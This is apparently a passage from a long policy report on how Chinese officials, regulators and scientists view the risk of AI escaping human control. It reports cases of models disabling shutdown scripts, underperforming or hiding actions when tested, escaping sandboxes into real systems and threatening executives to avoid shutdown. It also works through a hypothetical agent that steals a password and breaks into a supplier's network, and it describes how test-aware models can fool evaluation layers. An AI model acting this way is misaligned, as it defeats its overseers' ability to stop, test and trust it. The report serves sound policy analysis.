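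Next Chen asks ministries to work together, using a military term, "fighting as a system" (体系作战). He wants AI security built into security work in other important fields, with joint arrangements across departments. This resembles Xi's complaint in January that departments were issuing conflicting policies. The proposal also suits Chen's ministry, because it would give the ministry a reason to take part in AI decisions that might otherwise belong to the CAC or the industry ministry.

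The third remedy, better detection and warning of risks, is the one most relevant to runaway AI. Chen proposes a platform for supervising AI security, more research on how the technology is developing, and regular guides to risk prevention for companies and government departments. He also wants officials to assess potential dangers from emerging technologies scientifically. The proposal is more concrete than Xi's general request for monitoring and early warning, because an agency can build and fund a platform. Either a team that tests whether models can copy themselves or one that tracks foreign bots would fit the proposal, so the platform's value against loss of control would depend on what its staff were told to look for.

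Several of the other measures would speed up AI development. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chen wants more research on basic principles, chips, development frameworks and application software, along with national and local pools of data. He also wants faster construction of the "East Data, West Compute" network (东数西算), which sends computing work from China's crowded east to data centres further inland. These are sensible answers to his complaint about foreign technology controls. They could also reduce the risk of espionage if good domestic products led Chinese users to stop using foreign ones. But more chips and data would not reduce the danger of a system that its developers cannot supervise, and might bring such a system closer.

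Chen also wants faster work on laws specifically on AI research, development, application and oversight. The security minister sounds more impatient about this than the legislature's leaders, who in March had promised only to strengthen their research on AI law. Finally, he calls for new forms of public education and deeper international cooperation.

The official English report, in China Daily, makes the programme look more like ordinary technology regulation. It covers the coordination between departments, the supervision platform, the proposed laws and the warning that hostile forces threaten China's political security. It leaves out Chen's first answer to AI risk, which is Party leadership and stronger Party authority. It also omits the names of the two American models and the war with Iran.

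### What Chen means by international cooperation

Chen wants cooperation on access to AI and on who writes the rules. China Daily quotes his opposition to "hegemonism and technological barriers" and his call for fair international rules, technical exchange and open sharing of results. According to Martin, Chen calls AI an international public good and wants countries of the Global South to use it to close an "intelligence gap". Martin adds that analysts see Chinese companies' enthusiasm for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards.

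These passages don't mention two rival powers agreeing to test dangerous models together or to limit what they build. Gao concludes that Beijing views AI safety in adversarial terms, not as a shared humanitarian mission. He reads the article as a message to Chinese companies and foreign competitors that China would never compromise on data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. He also thinks it drew a red line before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI risk, ahead of Xi's summit with President Donald Trump, planned for 24 September.

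His point about political security is persuasive, since a minister could hardly offer to trade it away. His claim about timing is less certain. *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026) ("State security minister writes on six AI risks"), from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, reports that the article also appeared in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026. Chen had therefore probably finished writing some weeks earlier, though somebody still chose to post the text eleven days before the summit. A refusal to negotiate over political content would also leave room for agreements about cyberattacks on infrastructure or about models that escape their operators, since these would not require the Party to relax censorship.

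The likely writing date also explains why Chen did not mention the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, an omission Bloomberg noticed. On Saturday, the day before Chen's article came out, Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI's capabilities were outpacing safeguards. Bloomberg saw no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, and Chen could hardly have responded to the essay in a magazine article published the next day. The omission is therefore poor evidence that he had considered a slowdown and rejected it.

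### The danger missing from the list

Chen does not use the word *shikong* (loss of control) in any of his six risks, or describe a runaway system in other words. In most of his examples, the AI works well for its user, and China suffers because that user is an enemy or a competitor.

| Risk in Chen's article | Who or what causes the harm | Does the AI do what its user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Political and ideological security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | Yes |
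| Cyberattack | Some countries and organisations | Yes |
| Espionage and data leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users, insecure agent tools | Usually, but an outsider can take over an agent |
| Technology controls and monopoly | Unnamed countries that lead in AI | The harm comes from lack of access |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information, outdated law | Not always |
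| Military change | Armed forces that make better use of AI | Yes |

Two passages come close to describing AI that escapes human control. In one, an outsider takes over an agent. Its owner has lost control of it, but another person now directs it, so the remedy is better computer security. In the other, on social governance, Chen worries about opaque systems, biased results, unclear responsibility and legislators who cannot keep up. Some of his examples might qualify as loss of control under the broad definition in the Tsinghua glossary, but he does not suggest that a system might resist correction or pursue its own aims.

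People could also lose control of cyber operations in which AI fights AI, since automated attack and defence leave them less time to intervene. Chen treats the automation as an advantage for the attacker and doesn't ask whether the attacker could stop the system.

Chen could have included the subject without political risk, because Xi had spoken publicly about *shikong* and human control in July and officials are usually safe when they repeat Xi. In August, more than three weeks before Chen's article went online, the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, printed an essay by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and a co-author that went much further than Xi had. Xue Lan and Chen Ying (2026), in *以丰富国际公共产品供给引领人工智能全球治理* ("Leading global AI governance with a rich supply of international public goods"), quote Xi's demand that AI stay under human control. They warn of severe and unpredictable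 consequences if a system's goals depart from human intentions and people cannot intervene in time. They also report that AI systems have shown strategic deception, avoidance of intervention and a tendency towards self-preservation in experiments, so far mostly in simulated tests.

Chen discussed social bias and the misuse of personal data but left out loss of control. One explanation is that the ministry's counter-intelligence officers look for foreign agents and the people who help them, and an AI system outside human control acts for nobody. The dangers Chen did include make this less convincing. They are even further from catching spies than an AI system that copies itself onto other computers, so he was evidently willing to discuss dangers without a foreign culprit.

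Chen may also have left the subject to the regulators. The CAC published his article, and a day later it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which identifies loss of control as a core risk. Together the two documents cover more than either does alone. No public evidence shows that the two bodies divided the work on purpose, but Chen's six risks may not be the Chinese state's complete list. Bloomberg's description of Chen as seeing AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry fits his article well, but it doesn't necessarily apply to every official who works on AI.

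Another reason to be cautious about Chen's omissions is that, if Western attributions of Chinese cyber operations are correct, he also left out something his own ministry must know a great deal about. Chen selected the items for publication, to teach officials and companies to be vigilant and to put the blame abroad. The list is good evidence of the dangers the ministry wants people to notice, and some evidence that loss of control ranks low in its public messages. It can't show whether the ministry's analysts have privately warned the leadership about runaway AI, because their assessments are secret.

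The ministry's think tank, CICIR, can only partly fill this gap. Its analysts can develop an argument about runaway systems further than a minister could in an article for officials, but their publications can't replace the ministry's secret assessments.

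## What regulators' safety frameworks say about loss of control

China's regulators had written about loss of control two years before Chen left it out of his list. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, published the first of its AI Safety Governance Frameworks, and it has issued a new version every September since. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant, according to its introduction, to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes. All three versions have the same basic structure: principles, risks, measures against those risks, and guidelines for people who build and use AI, so a reader can compare what the committee wrote about loss of control from one year to the next.

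### From a remote possibility to reported cases

The 2024 version contained a short scenario. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, it said nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control. A laboratory can test whether a model is able to acquire resources or copy itself, but self-awareness is much harder to test for. The scenario doesn't need self-awareness, since a computer worm copies itself across networks without any. The phrase "cannot be ruled out" is cautious and commits the drafters to no date or probability.

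Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, describes it as a government draft written with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. TC260 kept the scenario, but it now begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. This is harder to regulate than gradual improvement, which lets officials tighten their tests after each new release. A leap could make a system dangerous between tests, so the safeguards would have to be ready beforehand.

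Version 2.0 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", that had no equivalent in the first version. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. They read the document as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risk, which is a sensible limit because neither group determines the Politburo's views.

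The CAC later published an expert interpretation on its website that went further. According to NDTV, it presented the new principle as a defence against runaway AI that could endanger humanity's survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose". China Daily (2025) attributes almost the same explanation to a commentary by Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, so the two may be one text. A professor's commentary has no legal force, but the regulator chose to publish the interpretation, which gives companies reason to read it when deciding how seriously to take the principle.

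TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls in its first principle for prompt action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development (人类生存发展). It also proposes work on shared guidelines for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), but gives no example of a catastrophe in that passage. "Survival and development" is broader than extinction, because something could set back human development without killing everyone, but the phrase comes closer to existential risk than anything in Xi's 2026 speeches.

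The biggest change in version 3.0 is in the preface, where TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. Recursive improvement means that AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same. The preface asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Version 2.0 imagined a future leap, while version 3.0 says that a process that could produce one has already begun. The preface offers no evidence for this claim and asks only for "attention and vigilance", a request too vague for anyone to show that a company had failed to meet it.

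| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI could escape control | It acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same kind of scenario, now set off by a sudden leap in intelligence | Recursive self-improvement could outrun human foresight; models have reportedly resisted shutdown and deceived testers |
| When | Possibly in the future | Possibly in the future | The first signs have appeared |
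| Principle on preventing loss of control | None | Added | Kept, with the behaviour of AI agents as a prominent case |

The dates suggest that regulators do not simply repeat Xi. In 2024 TC260 described machines competing with humans for control, and in 2025 it made the prevention of *shikong* a principle. Xi used the phrase "technology out of control" to the Politburo in January 2026 and spoke publicly about losing control of AI that July. By September 2026 the framework included some of his wording. Its principle on loss of control calls for laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and the prevention of abuse, to keep AI always under human control, which is very close to Xi's request in Shanghai. The passages on what AI models do wrong are better evidence of the regulators' own thinking, because Xi had said nothing on that subject for them to copy.

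### Where version 3.0 puts loss of control

TC260 sorts AI risks into three classes. Xi used the Chinese names of two of them, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, without defining them. Inherent (*neisheng*) risks are technical defects and weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI, or use it maliciously. Derivative (*yansheng*) risks are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and TC260 also includes in this class the possibility that AI escapes human control. If Xi used the words as the regulators do, his warning in Shanghai covered runaway AI twice, once by name and once under *yansheng*. The framework's English table of contents calls this class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, so English readers could mistake it for two classes.

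Loss of control also appears in the other two classes. The inherent risks of models include "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real capabilities or refuse a user's instructions. This is loss of control in the narrow sense, because the model departs from what people intend and undermines their means of noticing or stopping it.

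A box beside this entry describes cases attributed to industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions to get a better evaluation. Models also broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The box names no developer or country, but the last case fits the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, by escaped OpenAI agents.

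The framework concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. In a passage about a model that rewrites its own shutdown script, "controllable" can only have its technical meaning. Arcesati had found no clear evidence that China's leaders worry about alignment, but the regulators evidently do, since they list insufficient "safety alignment" in training as one reason a model may fail to absorb safety rules.

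The text uses "alignment" in more than one sense. Under data risks, TC260 warns that false or biased training material can interfere with a model's value alignment and lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes political content that the Party bans. A developer who reports that a model is well aligned could therefore mean that it accepts correction, that it follows the content rules, or both.

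The framework discusses the dangers of open-source models, which Xi did not mention when he promoted open source in Shanghai. It says that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy with one update. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders have trouble auditing them and users cannot adjust their safety rules. Both criticisms are fair, but the company that runs a closed model can at least switch it off if it gets out of control.

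The framework's application risks include those from AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains the new emphasis by saying that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that its actions in a computer network affect the physical world. The framework lists the risks that an agent will misunderstand an instruction, stray from the planned route or have its goal hijacked by an attacker. It lists separate risks for "embodied" AI, such as robots, including that one out-of-control machine could cause a chain of accidents across a warehouse or a group of vehicles.

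In Chen's article, a country or organisation directs the AI that carries out an attack. TC260's entry on autonomous cyberattack also describes an agent that is given a legitimate task but violates the rules, forms an intention to attack and breaks into a system by itself. The framework says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. A second box adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks in research and tests, and have got past the limits of their test environments. Chen's article and the framework came out a day apart, through channels that the same regulator oversees. Unlike the article, the framework gives officials investigating an attack a reason to check the company's own agent as well as look for a foreign hacker.

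### One risk from classification to safeguard

Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to find and repair faults in its software. The agent reaches a server it isn't allowed to enter, finds an administrator's password in an old file and logs in. From there it breaks into a supplier's network, because the faulty code came from the supplier. The repair succeeds, and no one at the electricity company ordered a break-in.

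In the framework's terms, the agent's behaviour has deviated from expectations. It has also abused permissions, which belongs under agent risks, and carried out an autonomous cyberattack. The overlap matters because TC260 organises its technical countermeasures by class of risk. The model's developer would look at the measures for inherent risks, which begin with how people build and train the model, while the electricity company would look at those for application risks. If each assumed the other's measures were enough, both could fail to stop the agent.

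The next step is to grade the risk by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) ("China's chilling warning on AI risk"), a Korean opinion article covering the later parts of the framework, reports five grades, with more detailed rules for each industry. The agent's work on electricity supply and its ability to plan long tasks without help would raise its grade, while use by a single company would lower it. Grading is meant to match the strength of the safeguards to the danger, so that a shop's chatbot doesn't need the same controls as an agent with access to a power grid.

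The most relevant part on safeguards is an appendix on managing agent risk. OhmyNews compares its method to a personnel system. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and requires human approval before high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and stops any processes still running. At the electricity company, the agent's identity would have shown which program had logged in, and narrow permissions might have kept it from reaching the old file. The server could also have refused the login until an engineer approved it. Cancelling the credentials afterwards would stop the agent from logging in the same way again.

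These are sound precautions against an agent that makes mistakes or is tricked by an attacker. They would work less well against one that avoids supervision, since cancelling an agent's credentials doesn't cancel a password it has stolen or stop a copy of it on an unknown machine. Human approval helps only if the agent asks for it and honestly describes what it plans to do. Following the appendix would still help, because an agent with few permissions can steal less and has fewer ways to avoid supervision.

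In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on"), from the state broadcaster 央广网, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review and spot-check them. But the framework reports that some models recognise a test and behave differently. If all three layers use the same kind of test, a model that can fool one can probably fool the others. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told the broadcaster that China still lacks regular specialist testing of how well safety guardrails work.

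A regulator who looked mainly at scale and setting would also grade a powerful model in a laboratory too low. Both factors concern how people use a product, but the escape from a test environment happened before the model reached any users. The third factor, intelligence, could correct this if officials gave it enough weight and the model had not hidden its abilities.

### How large a share of the risks

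Version 3.0 lists seventeen inherent risks, of which only "behaviour deviating from expectations" clearly describes a model escaping its operators' control. Seven of the seventeen concern data, including poor labelling and defects in synthetic data. Adding the risks for agents and robots and the first three cybersecurity risks brings the total to twenty-eight. Autonomous cyberattack is the only other clear case of loss of control, so such cases make up two of the twenty-eight, or about 7 per cent. A more generous count, which included agents that stray from their goals and groups of robots in which one goes out of control, would raise the share to 14 per cent.

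Page counts show a similar emphasis. In the Chinese edition, derivative risks, the class that explicitly includes AI escaping human control, take up about two pages, and the technical countermeasures to them about one. Those pages also cover AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. The appendix on agents takes up about nine of the forty-eight pages. The framework has far more practical advice for a company whose agent misuses a password than for a government facing a system that competes with humanity for control. Part of the reason must be that engineers know how to manage passwords, while nobody has a tested remedy for loss of control.

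Loss of control's small share of the count doesn't prove that the regulators think it unimportant, because counting gives equal weight to a badly labelled picture and a threat to human survival. The first two boxes in the text, described above, are both about AI acting beyond its orders. The drafters evidently thought that this subject needed concrete cases more than data labelling did.

The same lists include political and national concerns. Among the inherent risks, TC260 lists "certain countries" using monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. An export ban is a strange inherent risk, because it is a foreign government's decision and has nothing to do with how a model works. Its inclusion supports the view that Chinese officials use safety language to object to American policy. OhmyNews finds other items with no counterpart in American documents, such as illegal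 information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing tastes. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to take sides.

OhmyNews concludes that the United States sees the danger as technology escaping human beings, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. This fits the framework's ideological items but is hard to reconcile with its box about models that disable their own shutdown scripts. The article itself acknowledges that the framework covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate and adds others.

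The order of the risks in 3.0 also departs from the usual template. Chen's list and the 2024 draft standard for chatbots both opened with political security. TC260 begins the list in 3.0 with hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and goes on to unreliable safety mechanisms. In the entries on models and data, illegal information appears only as one possible result of an attack or of bad training material. This order is some evidence that TC260 approached the risks as an engineer would, at least when writing about the technology itself.

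### What companies have to do

None of the three frameworks is law. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance upgraded again"), the Chinese version of his interview, Wen calls 3.0 non-binding guidance, but also a "ruler" (标尺) that regulators can use to measure companies. Since the CAC reviews generative AI before its public release, a company would be unwise to ignore a document written under its guidance. Firms also have some influence over the text. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") lists industry among the drafters, alongside research institutes and one of the CAC's own technical centres. This gives the committee access to people who know how models behave but who also have a commercial reason to keep the guidance mild.

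The framework is not meant to slow development. Its general principles make innovation the first priority and call for tolerance of new research and products, including regulatory "sandboxes", which let companies try new things under supervision and correct their mistakes. These are unrelated to the technical sandboxes that models have escaped, which are isolated computer environments.

China's revised Cybersecurity Law has much greater authority but contains far less on loss of control. The legislature revised it on 28 October 2025, adding Article 20 on AI. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the article provides for state support for research, data and computing power, better ethics guidelines, and stronger risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. It sits in a chapter on support and promotion and describes what the state will do, not what a developer should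 do if its model resists shutdown. Concordia judges that it creates no new duties for developers and doesn't address particular AI risks.

The CAC, the state's economic planner and the industry ministry issued more specific guidelines, on AI agents, on 8 May 2026. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another Reuters report, published by The Standard, says the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Users should be told about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. These provisions may not be binding, since a compliance guide on Mondaq, a legal information site, classifies the document as policy.

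"Operational" probably refers to everyday failures. The guide's examples include a customer-service agent that issues refunds when it should only look up orders, and a programming agent that deletes a database. An agent that copied itself to avoid shutdown would also fall under this heading, and the developer would need the same ability to detect and block it. But the developer would have to look for different signs, because an agent that deletes a database by accident doesn't try to hide it.

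Stronger evidence that loss of control doesn't yet shape every part of China's AI rules comes from the practice guidelines for AI emergencies that TC260 published on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 appeared. The guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and rank incidents in four levels. According to Concordia, they give large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most serious level, and don't mention loss of control. TC260 had just made the prevention of *shikong* a principle, but a company following its emergency guidelines would have had no written procedure for a model that had escaped.

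Concordia is more hopeful about the guide, because the response teams, drills and reporting channels it describes could later be used for more extreme dangers. They probably could, since a team that has practised suspending a service at short notice would do better in any emergency, including one its instructions didn't cover. But suspending a service doesn't stop a copy of the model from running on someone else's computer, and monitoring for banned content wouldn't reveal a model that was hiding its abilities.

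Officials' attention had shifted by the time 3.0 came out. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, circumvent safety boundaries and attack real production systems. TC260 described the same behaviour two weeks later. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, so regulators could hardly treat the problem as purely American. Wang's warning is better evidence of official concern than the 2024 scenario because it addressed a specific, recent danger.

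The framework also has diplomatic uses. On 15 September, the day after its release, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings that AI might kill everyone. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that Guo also called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". TC260 publishes a full English translation with the Chinese text, so it clearly wants foreign readers. But advice on cancelling an agent's credentials would interest few diplomats, and its most likely readers are Chinese companies that expect the regulator to ask about such credentials.

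China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. It will be the best test of the regulators' intentions, because companies would have to comply with it, whereas they can treat the frameworks as advice. The standard could cover only identities, permissions and activity logs, which inspectors can check easily. To deal with the behaviour in TC260's boxes, it would also need to include tests of whether an agent stops when told to, even in the middle of a task, and whether it behaves the same when it doesn't know that anyone is watching.

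## What Chinese scientists and policy scholars argue

Some Chinese scientists had worried for years about the self-improving AI that TC260 described in 2026. In 2021 seven researchers, including Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun of Peking University, published a paper on the risks of AGI. In a passage Sheehan highlights, they argued that a system able to keep improving itself could set off an "intelligence explosion" and far surpass human ability. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had made similar arguments before, but Gao had lectured the Politburo and sat on senior advisory bodies.

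The paper gives three sources of danger: people can't interpret the model, its algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and its "consciousness" may be uncontrollable. "Consciousness" here seems to mean something like awareness of its own situation and an ability to scheme. Logogram finds the remedies confused. The paper recommends evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the best, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. A paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and says that only copying a whole human brain would work. The paper still shows that eminent Chinese scientists took the danger seriously.

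### Why a superintelligence might not protect people

By 2015, Huang was already thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that nothing fundamental prevents engineers from building a "superbrain", either in hardware or in simulation, and that machines can run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. He hoped that the superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity would merge into its evolution, though he admitted that it might be a devil. People who worry that humans will permanently lose the ability to shape their future could see such a merger as the disaster they fear.

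Huang later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. In 2023 he signed an American open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two years later he said that people should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He did not withdraw his support for a pause. According to Logogram, however, BAAI has not produced much safety research.

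Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made a more direct argument about extinction at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023. According to the official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023), he said that AI could cause human extinction in both the near term and the long term. His near-term argument does not require a superintelligence. He said that today's systems process information without understanding it, including what life and death are, and that people have no protection yet against AI that exploits human weaknesses. He therefore wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons, and opposed using AI to automate negotiations between countries.

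Zeng's long-term argument is that humans have not given a superintelligence any "practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding some may take decades. One way to support this argument is to compare a superintelligence with people, who protect each other because they need one another's help, fear punishment or care what happens to others. A system much more capable than humans might not need or fear them, and nobody knows how to make it care. Zeng added that people may have to change how they treat each other and other species. He didn't explain the connection, but he may have meant that an AI system could learn from humans how the strong treat the weak.

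In an interview with a People's Daily commentator, which appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng said he expects a superintelligence to develop its own consciousness and to think in ways that people can't understand, which would make it harder to control. This partly answers a possible objection, that a machine needs no reason to protect people if it simply does its work and stops when told. Zeng also doubts that today's main method of teaching models human values, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like, would still work. He hopes instead that AI can develop empathy and altruism by itself.

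Zeng's definition assumes that a superintelligence would be conscious, which many researchers would dispute. His argument doesn't need this assumption, because he also warns that even a small mismatch between the system's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe once the system is powerful enough. The system wouldn't have to be conscious for that to happen. Zeng concludes that it would be better to slow down.

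Chinese state media have published these views. Zeng's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), his own text of the UN speech, notes that the Global Times published it the next day. Zeng's text is slightly stronger than the UN's version because it warns of AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is probably China's most respected computer scientist, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes his speech at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yao said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". He thought the cause could be the nature of the machine or malicious people.

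In June 2025 Yao spoke of the "existential risks" (生存性风险) of large language models. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Daniel Fu, 2025) reports that his example was a model that tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening emails to company executives. This resembles the resistance to shutdown that TC260's framework described a year later, though one such case doesn't show that a model could defeat its operators.

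### Joint tests and contracts with machines

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng led the report, which came out in December 2025, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Other contributors came from Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, the People's Daily's website and several European universities. The report includes human survival among the things that AI could threaten. Its main complaint is that international negotiations take years, while models change every month or even every week, and some abilities appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size.

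The report proposes a monitoring network within a framework such as the United Nations, through which developers and governments would share information about the abilities of advanced models and safety incidents. Countries would regularly test the most advanced models together and publish the results. Major economies would accept each other's test results in high-risk areas, so that a company couldn't simply move to the most lenient country. Regulators would also share testing platforms and data.

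Getting governments to take part is difficult. A rival can learn how good a model is at espionage from a test of how well it can break into computer networks, so the most useful tests are also the ones that governments would least like to share. The report cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but the agency's inspectors verify what states declare, while the report mostly encourages developers and governments to volunteer information. It also says that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less willing to cooperate.

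Philosophers at Fudan University in Shanghai call the risk from artificial superintelligence "existential" in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference. They mostly mean that AI will change how humans exist, as people become part of intelligent systems, rather than that it could cause human extinction.

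The report suggests that humans and machines make "intelligent contracts". Software would watch for conflicts between the two sides, suspend any it could not settle and leave the final decision to people. The report acknowledges that a state that made an agreement out of necessity may leave it once it is strong enough. It says that a more positive kind of contract avoids this problem, but it is hard to see why a superintelligence would keep its side unless it already cared about people.

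Yang Qingfeng, the report's lead author, had earlier argued in the *Journal of Yanbian University* (2025) that a superintelligence told to shut down should treat humans as ends in themselves and switch itself off, without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself. This idea has the same difficulty, because it describes well how a safe system would behave without explaining how to build one.

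### Scholars who fear American dominance or wasted money

In an article written after ChatGPT appeared, Huang Rihan of the Central University for Nationalities and Yao Haolong, then a master's student at Huaqiao University, present American dominance of AI as the danger (discussed in Arcesati and Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*, 2024). They argue that the United States uses its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony. Xi has said that the AI revolution could let China "overtake on the curve", but Huang and Yao think this will be difficult. They expect generative AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots", with a few countries holding a monopoly. They also fear that Western countries will use it to manipulate public opinion, and that ChatGPT's need for data will expose government secrets.

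As a remedy, they say China should spread AI more widely by setting up regional organisations that work together on large models, sharing training data and technology with other countries, and helping to build their infrastructure. Rebecca Arcesati says such pessimism became more common in China after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips, so it has a real basis. The prediction of a monopoly has proved less accurate. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in January 2025 that China can compete at the frontier.

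People can fear both American dominance and runaway AI without contradiction, but the two fears lead to different policies. Although sharing powerful models with many countries would make those countries less dependent on American companies, it would also make it harder to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

Others think China is building too much AI or expecting too much from it. Daniel Fu reports that Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warned that local governments' tax breaks and investments could create overcapacity. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences saw no need for every province to build the same projects and feared that this would lead to bad debts. Xi also asked officials in July 2025 whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

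Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, compares AI to the Solow paradox, the observation that investment in computers was slow to raise measured productivity. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences worries more about workers, because he sees no sign that the gains from technology trickle down to employment. Neither argument depends on a position on superintelligence or on whether AI models are dangerous.

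Other sceptics doubt large models themselves. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, called the field exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance, and complained that large models crowd out basic research. His scepticism is limited to this route to AGI. In April 2025 Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said that large models were overhyped and still far from being real tools of production. But less than a year and a half later, another senior CAC official warned that frontier models were attacking real production systems.

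Daniel Fu calls scepticism about large models the prevailing consensus, but the survey he relies on dates from March 2023, before China had a chatbot of its own. He acknowledges that some of the experts may have changed their minds since.

Some people in AI policy dismiss talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms such as biased algorithms. Sheehan describes this as a worldwide dispute and does not attribute it to Chinese scholars in particular. In the accounts of their article, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong do not call such talk a Western trick to hold China back. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, comes closer to dismissing it, because he stresses present harms. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary.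 He was thinking of problems such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. But he has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, so he does not treat the distant danger as a distraction.

The former diplomat Fu Ying accepts that AI may bring catastrophic risks but rejects the case for limiting open models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, has warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could end in catastrophe. Fu Ying replied in a 2025 newspaper article that open models may be easier to misuse, but that their transparency helps people find problems. Her argument also serves a national interest, because Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models and limits on them would suit Western companies.

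### How the scientists got their own institute

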